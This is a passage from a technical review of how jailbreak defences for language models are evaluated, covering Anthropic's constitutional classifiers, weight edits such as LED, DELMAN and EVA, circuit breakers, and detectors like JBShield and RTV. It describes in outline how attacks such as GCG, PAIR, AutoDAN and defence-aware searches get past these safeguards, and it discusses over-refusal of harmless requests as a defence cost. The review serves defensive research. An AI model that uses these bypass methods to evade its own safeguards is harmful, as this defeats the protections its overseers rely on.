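The most extensively tested safeguards are classifiers that Anthropic trained to protect its Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Anthropic expands this data by translating and rewording it, putting requests inside known jailbreaks and having a model invent new attacks. It also adds harmless material so that the classifiers learn what to let through.

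One classifier checks the prompt. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, predicts after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer at any point. Its prediction after token $T$ during training is

$$p_T = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_T$ is the classifier's raw score at that token and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so training gradually comes to use the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single high score is enough to end the answer.

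To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to almost any harmful question in a field. It offered up to $15,000 and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model compared their results with an unrestricted model's answers. No submitted jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unrestricted model's.

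That version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the ASR was about 14 per cent with no classifiers, 2 per cent with the input classifier and 0.5 per cent with both. Sharma and colleagues think the 14 per cent figure is low because participants had changed the meaning of their requests to get past the classifiers.

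A later version, for chemical weapons only, was much more practical, but the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier one. In an automated test with new jailbreaks, the later version cut the ASR from 86 to under 5 per cent. The starting rate was high partly because Anthropic had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The later version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

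Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured both on the same system. They first found attacks that hide the harm so that neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful by itself. An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, makes this harder but costs 50 per cent more than the old pair. To save money, they had a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe that reads the main model's activations in every layer, much like the harmfulness probe that Zou and colleagues had tried. The model has already computed those activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. For exchanges it passes on, the system combines the two raw scores:

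$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
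| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first system cost about as much as the 2025 one, the last would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the model. The fall in cost and the low refusal rate are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance that the last accounted for at most one of the 14 high-risk jailbreaks found across the two.

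People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with small and large classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues used two such attacks on a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49.0 per cent with the other.

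### How safeguards compare with weight edits

A company can update a separate classifier within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards in June, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic writes that testers from CAISI, a US government centre, consider the old and new safeguards extremely strong, but it gives no figures from their tests.

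Updates can also reduce false alarms. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's constitution in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85 per cent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

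A classifier affects only the exchanges it flags, whereas a weight edit, though it can be just as quick to make, changes the model for every user. The operator can also set different safeguards for different users. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic limits it to trusted partners.

Weight edits still have the advantage with open models, because users can leave out an added safeguard. They also cause no delay, whereas a safeguard can add computation, from 1 per cent more for a reminder to many times more for SmoothLLM.

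### When can failure rates be multiplied?

A developer can also combine an edited model with added safeguards, so that an attack has to get past both. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable its separate safeguards, according to SecurityWeek.

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of the two layers. If each fails on 10 per cent of jailbreaks, the product is 1 per cent. The correct formula, however, is

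$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails})$$

The last term is how often B fails on the jailbreaks that got past A. It equals B's overall failure rate only if the two layers fail independently. If both miss the same jailbreaks, the combined failure rate is still 10 per cent. Some overlap arises just because some jailbreaks are harder to stop than others. Suppose half of the jailbreaks never get past either layer and the other half get past each layer 20 per cent of the time, independently. Each layer still fails on 10 per cent overall, but both fail on $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, or 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

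Zhang and colleagues' results can be used to check this for real guards. They report how often each attack succeeds on Llama 3 8B alone, what share of its prompts each guard lets through, and how often the attack gets past both. For some of their tests, the table compares the last rate with the product of the first two. GuardReasoner is a guard that reasons in writing before it decides. DrAttack splits a request into parts, and ActorAttack spreads it over several turns.

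| Guard | Attack | Succeeds on model | Gets past guard | Product | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | GCG | 13.0% | 38.0% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard | Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.8% | 56.2% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| WildGuard | DrAttack | 10.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| GuardReasoner | DrAttack | 10.0% | 36.0% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| GuardReasoner | ActorAttack | 22.7% | 72.7% | 16.5% | 16.0% |
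| SelfGrader | Translated requests | 4.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Multiplying the model's failure rate by the guard's clearly underestimates the risk in four of the six rows, and in two of those by half or more. Llama Guard let through 38 per cent of all GCG prompts but about 77 per cent of those that worked on the model. A likely reason is that a prompt that hides its harm from the model often hides it from the guard too.

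Layers that use different information should miss fewer of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the main model's activations. Its scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more jailbreaks than combining the two classifiers. But these correlations were measured on a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who can keep trying against the whole system will look for prompts that get past every layer.

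## What should a safety edit be compared with?

A low attack success rate after an edit doesn't show that the edit was useful. The model may have already refused most of the requests, a sentence in the prompt might have worked as well, or the edit may have left the model unable to answer anything. Testers can rule out these explanations by running the same attacks on other versions of the model. The unedited model shows the total change, and adding a safety reminder to its prompt shows how much of that change is possible without an edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data. A control edit at a random or arbitrary location shows whether the choice of location matters. Comparing the edit with other defences shows whether a developer should prefer it, provided that the tester has tuned them with equal care. Testers also need to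 use the same requests, number of attempts and judge for every version, since Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the judge alone can turn a high attack success rate into a low one.

### How well the unedited model already refuses

The same edit looks more effective on a weakly aligned model, because that model gives more harmful answers to begin with. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* put 100 harmful requests to several undefended models, with up to 80 tries per request. Without a jailbreak, at least one try succeeded for 98 per cent of the requests on Vicuna, 27 per cent on Llama 3 and 9 per cent on Llama 2. The study also ran four attacks that use a language model to write jailbreaks, with the same number of tries. The highest success rate among them was 94 per cent on Llama 3 and 91 per cent on Vicuna, so on Vicuna repeating the plain request worked better than any of the attacks. A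 defence that lowers the ASR on Vicuna may therefore be making the model refuse plain harmful requests rather than resist jailbreaks.

The starting attack success rate (ASR) also affects how large an improvement looks. LED, which retrains a few chosen layers, cut the average ASR by 86 points on Mistral but by only 20 points on Llama 2, where the rate started at 20.8 per cent. The edit looks about four times as effective on Mistral when measured in points, but its proportional reduction was larger on Llama 2, at 98 per cent compared with 88. Proportional reductions can also mislead when few attacks succeed, since a fall from two successes to one counts as a halving.

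Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that testers should measure what a defence adds to a model's existing safety. They report results for plain harmful requests separately from those for jailbreaks, which shows whether an edit has mostly taught a model to refuse the plain requests.

Weakly aligned models are still useful for ranking defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* used Vicuna and GPT-3.5 for this because a high starting attack success rate leaves more room for defences to differ, and then tested its preferred defences on newer models. However, the improvement on Vicuna is a poor forecast of what a well-aligned model would gain.

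### A safety prompt and ordinary fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues included a safety reminder in their tests of LED. On Mistral, it cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 64.8 to 3.3 per cent, which left almost no room for an edit to do better on those requests. Against the five attacks, the reminder lowered the average ASR only from 97.0 to 77.5 per cent. Zou and colleagues found that a safety prompt gave no protection against optimised images. The prompt also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation about pictures by 3.3 per cent, while circuit breakers changed the score by less than 0.5 per cent.

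A safety prompt can also be part of the test without anyone presenting it as a defence. In the DELMAN experiments, Wang and colleagues ran Llama 2 with its default prompt, which includes instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content. Vicuna's default prompt has no such instructions. The comparison between the edited and unedited Llama 2 is still fair, because both had the same prompt. But the near-zero ASR is the result of the edit and the instructions together, and anyone who runs an open model can delete the instructions.

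Fine-tuning with LoRA on the same data is a more demanding comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that LoRA training on the same 200 requests improved Mistral by 49 points, compared with 86 for LED, and Llama 2 by 12 points, compared with 20 for LED. When they gave LoRA more data, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Wang and colleagues' LoRA baseline is less informative. They used the same 200 HarmBench requests for LoRA and the edit, but LoRA was trained on a separate safe answer to each request, written by GPT-4, while the edit aimed for a single stock refusal. They argue that a model fine-tuned on one sentence would say nothing else. That is a real danger, but in the later EVA tests the edit blocked far fewer attacks when it used individual refusals, so some of its lead over LoRA may come from the stock sentence. The edit also had a penalty for changing answers to harmless questions, while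 LoRA was trained only on harmful requests. A fairer baseline would train LoRA on the stock refusal together with harmless examples, so that it learned when not to use the refusal.

The LoRA training was also brief, with one pass over the 200 examples, or about 25 updates. Its results on Llama 2 were uneven, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. It cut GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 39 to 2 per cent, but on JailbreakBench the rate rose from 46 to 50 per cent.

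### Editing at an arbitrary place

EVA rewrites an MLP's weights so that chosen harmful words or parts of an image lead to a refusal. To test whether the choice of image token matters, Wang and colleagues repeated the edit on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with a random token from each image. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on attacks that combine harmful images with text, and utility on MM-Vet-v2, a test of general ability with images.

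The unedited model had an ASR of 51 per cent and a general score of 56.9. Editing on a random token cut the ASR to 0, but the general score fell to 10.4. Always using the first token also cut the ASR to 0, with a general score of 12.1. Editing on the token that EVA picks by attention cut the ASR to 0 as well, but left the general score at 55.5.

The random edit scored perfectly on ASR, but so would a model that refuses everything or can no longer say anything sensible about a picture, since it gives no harmful answers. The choice of token did not affect measured safety, but it almost entirely determined whether the model was still usable. Most tokens in an image represent ordinary things, so tying refusal to an arbitrary one probably makes the model refuse ordinary pictures too.

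The experiment gives less support to using attention to choose the token. Wang and colleagues tried three other rules, two based on similarity to the harmful word's key and one based on gradients. These left ASRs of 8, 5 and 2 per cent, with general scores of 54.4, 55.2 and 56.0. Any sensible rule seems to find a suitable token, and the main advantage of attention is that the model has already computed it.

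A control with text showed the same pattern. In this control for DELMAN, Wang and colleagues edited Llama 2 using the third-last word of each request instead of the harmful word. The GCG attack still almost always failed, but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.09, compared with 6.31 after the normal edit. The control is imperfect because the third-last word of a harmful request may sometimes be the harmful one.

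Both controls compare a damaging edit with a mild one. A stricter control would weaken the arbitrary edit until it reduced utility no more than the chosen edit does, and then compare the ASRs. If the weakened edit still blocked the attacks, the choice of place would not matter, but if the attacks succeeded, the case for choosing the place carefully would be much stronger than it is now.

### Five defences in one test

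Wang and colleagues also compared EVA with four alternatives. The table gives the MT-Bench score and the average ASR over the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks on four sets of requests. The ASRs for Llama 2 come from the DELMAN paper, which did not test circuit breakers.

| Defence | Vicuna 7B: ASR | Vicuna 7B: MT-Bench | Llama 2 7B: ASR | Llama 2 7B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
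| LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 1.2% | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.3% | 5.25 | – | 6.05 |
| EVA | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

EVA had the lowest ASR on both models, but on Vicuna it led circuit breakers by only 0.6 points. The collections hold 500 requests in all, and with three attacks on each, chance could easily produce a gap of about one point between two equally good defences. EVA's lead over LED on Vicuna is larger, but about two thirds of it comes from GCG on JailbreakBench, where LED did unusually badly. Over the other eleven combinations of attack and collection, LED averaged 6.5 per cent and EVA 5.8 per cent.

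The defences differ much more in their MT-Bench scores. If these scores are right, a developer using Vicuna would choose EVA or SafeDecoding and avoid LED, even though the three have similar ASRs.

However, Wang and colleagues did not set up all the rival methods with equal care. They mostly used the designers' published settings, which suit the models the designers used but may not suit others. EVA had another advantage in the image tests, because Wang and colleagues compared layers on MM-SafetyBench and MM-Vet-v2, the same benchmarks they used for the final results. This advantage may be slight, since the best layers were the ones that earlier work had already recommended for the underlying language models.

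### When another group runs the same defence

The original papers on LED, circuit breakers and SafeDecoding all reported little loss of utility, but Wang and colleagues measured larger losses for all three. The next table gives MT-Bench scores before and after each defence.

| Defence | Model | Designers' test | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Vicuna 7B | 6.70 → 6.63 | 6.77 → 6.61 |
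| SafeDecoding | Llama 2 7B | 6.38 → 6.07 | 6.89 → 6.17 |
| LED | Llama 2 7B | 6.55 → 6.48 | 6.89 → 5.80 |
| LED | Mistral 7B | 7.26 → 7.08 | 7.93 → 7.09 |
| LED | Vicuna 7B | not tested | 6.77 → 3.70 |
| Circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | 7.60 → 7.53 | 7.93 → 5.98 |

The two tests of LED disagree on Llama 2, where the measured loss was 0.07 in one and 1.09 in the other, and on Mistral, where it was 0.18 and 0.84. LED's fall to 3.70 on Vicuna doesn't contradict the results of its designers, Zhao and colleagues, because they did not test it on that model.

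The choice of layers can't explain the gap on Llama 2, since both groups edited the same six layers and aimed for refusals at the same three. But Zhao and colleagues trained on requests from a 2023 competition, while Wang and colleagues trained on HarmBench requests with answers by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the method from its description, and any detail the description left out could have changed the result. They report that no official code was available, although the LED paper announces a public repository.

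Both groups tested circuit breakers on the second release of Mistral 7B Instruct, so the model version does not explain the difference either, but the training settings might. Zou and colleagues chose their settings for Mistral and Llama 3 and adjusted the data to each model. The EVA paper states only that most of the rival methods used default configurations. By July 2026, Wang and colleagues had not released EVA's code for language models and instead referred readers to DELMAN's code. Outsiders therefore cannot easily find out why circuit breakers lost almost two points in one test and almost nothing in the other.

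The groups' results are closest for SafeDecoding, which relies on a fine-tuned copy of the model. Xu and colleagues, who designed it, had published their copies for Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Wang and colleagues used them. Zhao and colleagues also used the published Llama 2 copy and found a loss of 0.56, between the other two results. Sharing the finished weights seems to prevent some of the disagreement that comes from rebuilding a method, though three defences are too few to prove this.

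MT-Bench scores are also noisy. The three groups scored an unedited Mistral 7B at 7.26, 7.60 and 7.93, so comparing one group's edited model with another group's original would be meaningless. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LoRA appeared to raise Llama 3.1's score from 7.79 to 8.14, which is more likely to be chance than a benefit of learning to refuse. A reported loss of 0.07, or EVA's gain of 0.07 on Vicuna, could easily be chance, but a loss of 1.95 is too large for that.

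### Why MT-Bench can miss the cost

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, which a language model marks out of ten. Wang and colleagues added seven more tasks, most with short answers, and scores on these sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the MT-Bench score. On Llama 3.1, SafeDecoding raised the MT-Bench score from 7.79 to 8.05, but accuracy fell from 73.7 to 34.0 per cent at choosing the right reply in a dialogue and from 92.2 to 61.7 per cent at telling positive from negative film reviews. This fits SafeDecoding's method, which changes the first two tokens of an answer. Those tokens may be the whole answer to a multiple-choice question but matter little in a long reply.

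LED on Vicuna showed the reverse pattern. The MT-Bench score almost halved, while none of the seven other scores fell by more than 3.1 points. One of those seven is not very informative because it is hard to believe. It puts Vicuna at 98.2 per cent on school mathematics problems, about the same as the much newer Qwen2.5 7B.

None of these tests is designed to detect over-refusal. A model could refuse every question containing the word "attack" and keep its MT-Bench score if none of the benchmark's 80 conversations contained it. Circuit breakers barely changed Llama 3's MT-Bench score but nearly tripled the share of harmless real requests that the model refused.

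Tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble ones a model should refuse. Two common ones are XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024). A typical prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. The over-refusal rate is the share of these harmless prompts that the model refuses. XSTest also includes harmful prompts with similar wording, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

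An over-refusal test is only informative if the defence was not trained on it. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the data used to train circuit breakers to preserve harmless behaviour, so a good XSTest score would be little evidence that the method avoids over-refusal. They measured refusals on real conversations instead. Wang and colleagues' utility tests for DELMAN and EVA include no over-refusal test. This is a serious gap for edits that tie refusal to particular words, because people who use those words for harmless reasons are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

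Over-refusal also affects how to interpret a difference in ASR. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing steering methods increase over-refusal when they reduce jailbreaks, and allow more jailbreaks when they reduce over-refusal. Most defences have a setting that controls this trade-off, such as a threshold or the steering strength. If defence A has an ASR of 5 per cent and refuses 20 per cent of harmless prompts, while defence B has an ASR of 10 per cent and refuses 8 per cent, neither is clearly better, because a stricter setting might give B the same results as A. A fair test fixes one of the two rates and compares the other, as Zou and colleagues did when they set their harmfulness probe to refuse about as many harmless requests as circuit breakers.

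*TERM* (2026) plots the share of attacks blocked against over-refusal for its own method and seven others. Its method did best on both measures for all three models. People who run such comparisons usually include a method of their own, so results like this need independent confirmation.

### Independent comparisons

Two benchmarks from September 2026 compare defences without promoting a new one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested 15 safeguards that check prompts, rewrite prompts or check answers. It allowed similar attacks the same number of queries, and it dropped safeguards that made ordinary answers much worse before measuring how many attacks the rest stopped. A defence therefore could not win by making ordinary answers much worse, as EVA's random edit would have done if judged on ASR alone. No safeguard was best everywhere, as several earlier comparisons had also found.

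Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 4B, and measured ASR, over-refusal, answer quality and delay. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the model and the attack, and defences sometimes made a model substantially slower, less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Both benchmarks leave out weight edits and test defences that work while the model is running, which are easier to attach to many models and to switch on and off. The side-by-side figures for DELMAN, EVA and LED therefore come from teams comparing their own method with others. An outside group could settle much of the disagreement by testing the designers' own edited weights with the same attacks, the same judge and an over-refusal test that none of the methods had used in training.

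## What happens when attacks are made for the edited model?

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) that designers report for safety edits come from static tests, which replay jailbreaks found on the unedited model. An attacker with access to the edited model can search for new jailbreaks, which usually succeed more often than the old ones. Many defences that looked almost perfect in static tests have failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

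### Why old jailbreaks fail on a changed model

An automated attack fits its prompts to one model. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score reaches 2.0, and the attack stops searching once it has lowered a harmful request's score to 1.95. If a weight edit unrelated to safety then moves each prompt's score up or down by 0.1 at random, about half of the old jailbreaks will score 2.05 and be refused. The attack success rate (ASR) will halve in a static test, which reuses the old prompts, but a new search against the edited model could reach 1.95 as easily as before.

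Real jailbreaks vary in how far they exceed the threshold. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a jailbreak made on one model is more likely to work on another if it is strong on the first and the two models represent prompts similarly. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes also transfer better when they push the activations further from refusal.

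*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG suffixes made on a small Qwen3 model against seven other models. The suffixes succeeded about 22 to 36 per cent of the time on other Qwen models and less than 2 per cent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An edited model is much closer to its original than these models are to each other, so more jailbreaks should transfer between them. Transfer also depends on the type of attack. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR's readable prompts transferred from Vicuna to other models more often than GCG's suffixes did, with one exception.

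A control edit could show how much of a fall in ASR comes simply from changing the model. The tester would make a change of the same size that teaches the model nothing about refusing, then rerun the old jailbreaks. The arbitrary edits that Wang and colleagues tried can't serve as this control because they also taught the model to refuse.

A static test is still realistic for some attackers. If a company edits a public model and offers it only through a chat window, outsiders can't see the new weights, so they may well try jailbreaks found on the public original. But they could also attack the edited model directly with PAIR, which requires only the model's replies, or find jailbreaks on a stand-in model. Angell and colleagues showed that jailbreaks transfer better when the stand-in is trained on the target's answers to harmless prompts.

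### Fresh attacks on EVA

Wang and colleagues reran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against each language model edited with EVA. For text, EVA works the same way as DELMAN, so the results apply to both. The table gives the average ASR over the twelve combinations of attack and request collection, and the highest ASR a fresh attack reached in any one combination.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, static test | Edited, regenerated test | Highest in regenerated test |
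|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |

The gap between the two tests is widest on Qwen2.5, where attacks got past the edit on about one request in 80 in the static test and one in nine in the regenerated test. GCG's success rate rose from zero to 13.0 per cent and AutoDAN's from 0.3 to 15.0 per cent, but PAIR's rose only from 3.3 to 5.8 per cent. PAIR's rate also rose by no more than three points on Vicuna and Mistral, as expected if its old prompts had already transferred well to the edited model. AutoDAN's results are harder to explain, because its prompts are readable like PAIR's, but its success rate on Mistral rose from 10.5 to 19.0 per cent.

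Even when new attacks were made for the edited models, the edit prevented 82 to 86 per cent of the successes on Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The improvement therefore can't be due merely to the model having changed.

These rates are still lower bounds. Wang and colleagues call the attacks adaptive, but they kept the settings they had used on the unedited models and did not design the attacks around the edit. The searches also missed jailbreaks that already existed. On one collection, GCG's success rate against the edited Mistral was 14 per cent with prompts made for the unedited model and 3 per cent with prompts made for the edited one. Taking the higher of the two rates for each combination of attack and collection raises Mistral's average from 12.2 to 13.3 per cent.

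The study regenerated images for the edited model in one test, which used LLaVA and an attack that adds optimised noise to an image. The attack succeeded on 63.5 per cent of requests before the edit. On the edited model, it succeeded on none with the old images and 12.5 per cent with images made for that model. Most of the other image attacks use ready-made pictures that don't depend on the target model, so there was nothing to regenerate.

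### Fresh attacks on strengthened refusal components

Chu and colleagues scale up the parts of a model that detect harm and produce refusals. They also ran GCG against their edited models. The next table shows their safety rates converted to ASRs. For each model, the static column uses the combination of components that best resisted GCG. The last two columns are for PAIR.

| Model | GCG: unedited | GCG: static | GCG: regenerated | PAIR: unedited | PAIR: edited |
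|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 5% | 13% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 13% | 38% | 98% | 66% |
| Guanaco 7B | 90% | 55% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% | 11% | 30% | 96% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47% | 0% | 11% | 52% | 6% |
| Average | 56.8% | 14.2% | 29.3% | 61.0% | 42.7% |

In the static test, the edit prevents three quarters of GCG's successes, but it prevents only about half when the attacks are made for the edited model. It works best on models that already refused fairly well, and does little for Guanaco, an early open chat model with weak safety training. This makes sense because the method amplifies a signal already in the model.

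PAIR still succeeded on 80 per cent of requests against the edited Qwen2.5, compared with 5.8 per cent in the regenerated test of EVA on the same model. Some of that difference may be due to EVA, but PAIR was also much weaker in the EVA test. It succeeded on only 53.5 per cent of requests against the unedited model, compared with 96 per cent for Chu and colleagues, who used other requests and another judge. An attack's success rate on the unedited model is a useful check on its strength. EVA's near-zero results on the two Llama models are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same attacks often failed against those models before the edit. The random search that usually succeeded against Llama 2 in JailbreakBench would be a harder test.

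### Attacks designed around the defence

Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests. Attacks tuned to each defence raised most rates above 90 per cent, and the rate for circuit breakers reached 100 per cent on HarmBench requests. The attack on circuit breakers used only written prompts, unlike Schwinn and Geisler's. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, the participants together always found a successful attack, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

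The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested included prompts, filters and fine-tuned models, but no closed-form weight edit, in which the designer solves an equation for the new weights. Their result therefore applies to DELMAN and EVA only by analogy. Circuit breakers are the closest comparison, since they too change the weights using examples of harmful content, and they had similarly low ASRs against general-purpose attacks. But circuit breakers disrupt the internal states that produce a harmful answer, while EVA ties refusal to words in the request, so an attack could defeat one and not the other. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their attack success rates aren't comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. The study gives good reason to distrust a low ASR from a general-purpose attack, but it doesn't show how well a defence-aware attack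 on EVA would work.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a defence that uses a model's activations to give each prompt two scores, one for harmful content and one for resemblance to a known type of jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high. A second component then adjusts the activations to make a refusal more likely. JBShield's designers reported an attack success rate of 0 per cent on Llama 3 8B, even for an attack aimed at both scores. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that the designers did not describe that attack in detail or release its code.

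Derya and Sunar's defence-aware attack reached an ASR of 53.4 per cent against JBShield's detector and 30.7 per cent against the version that adjusts activations. They calculated these rates over the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, so the attack succeeded on 47 and 27 of the original 100, respectively. JBShield is vulnerable because it flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so a prompt escapes if either is low. Recalibrating it with more or fewer examples did not remove this weakness.

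They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. This gives a list of 15 numbers, $f(x)$, which they call a fingerprint. RTV learns the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the fingerprints separately for 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones. It then computes a new prompt's distance from each group,

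$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu)}$$

and flags the prompt if even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The covariance makes the distance depend on how much each group normally varies. With a single number instead of 15, suppose harmless prompts average 0.1 and harmful ones 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A jailbreak at 0.3 is then four standard deviations from either group and stands out, although 0.3 is not an extreme value. RTV lets plain harmful requests through and leaves the model to refuse them.

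RTV caught all 164 test prompts made by the attack that had beaten JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV, assuming the attacker knew the fingerprint, the calibration data and the threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7 per cent of 100 requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They explain that the attacker's two aims conflict because suppressing refusal moves the fingerprint away from the harmless group. The few successes took 181 steps on average, while most searches used nearly all the 600 allowed. This suggests that a somewhat longer search would not have helped much, though they did not test one.

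Testing the replacement this way clearly improves on JBShield's original evaluation, but 7 per cent is not the success rate of the best available attack. RTV detected only 58 per cent of PAIR's prompts and 72 per cent of AutoDAN's, while JBShield detected 77 and 97 per cent. An attacker could avoid the computationally intensive search by using PAIR, although the model may still refuse some of the prompts that RTV misses. RTV's threshold also allows about 5 per cent false alarms, a hundred times the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's latest classifier system refuses. At 1 per cent false alarms, RTV caught 81 per cent of the prompts that had evaded JBShield. All these results are for one model.

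Like RTV, another recent detector has passed its own designers' defence-aware test. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time on average against earlier defences, but that its own detector withstood them. JBShield also passed its designers' test, so outsiders need to repeat these tests.

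### Must a defence stop every attacker?

Nasr and colleagues say that a defence which fails against any attack of the kind they study "cannot be considered robust". They don't count a defence as secure just because breaking it takes more computation, unless the amount needed is out of reach, so one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not qualify. They point to earlier research on image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke published defences.

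Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, set the more modest goal of increasing the resources an attack requires, rather than making attacks impossible. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, accepting that filters can block unsophisticated attacks and are useful as one part of a defence.

A defence can be breakable and still useful if it makes attacks harder. The disagreement is about whether the added difficulty keeps casual attackers out for long. A skilled attacker has to find a jailbreak only once and can then publish it. Everyone who downloads an edited open model has the same weights, so a prompt that works on one copy should work on the others, and people can reuse it without searching for their own. The added difficulty lasts longer if each target needs its own jailbreak. When Bayoumi and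 colleagues took prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen model and tried each once on Llama with the same defence, only 7 per cent worked.

Researchers can test either claim if they state the attacker's access, computing budget and number of attempts. The worst-case claim is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(I, B, K)} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \le x$$

where $\mathcal{A}(I, B, K)$ is the set of all attacks that use access $I$, budget $B$ and at most $K$ attempts per request. A single attack with an ASR above $x$ refutes the claim. Failed attacks can support it but never prove it, because there may always be a better one.

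The practical claim compares what an attacker must spend to reach the same ASR with and without the defence:

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{B_{\text{defended}}(x)}{B_{\text{undefended}}(x)}$$

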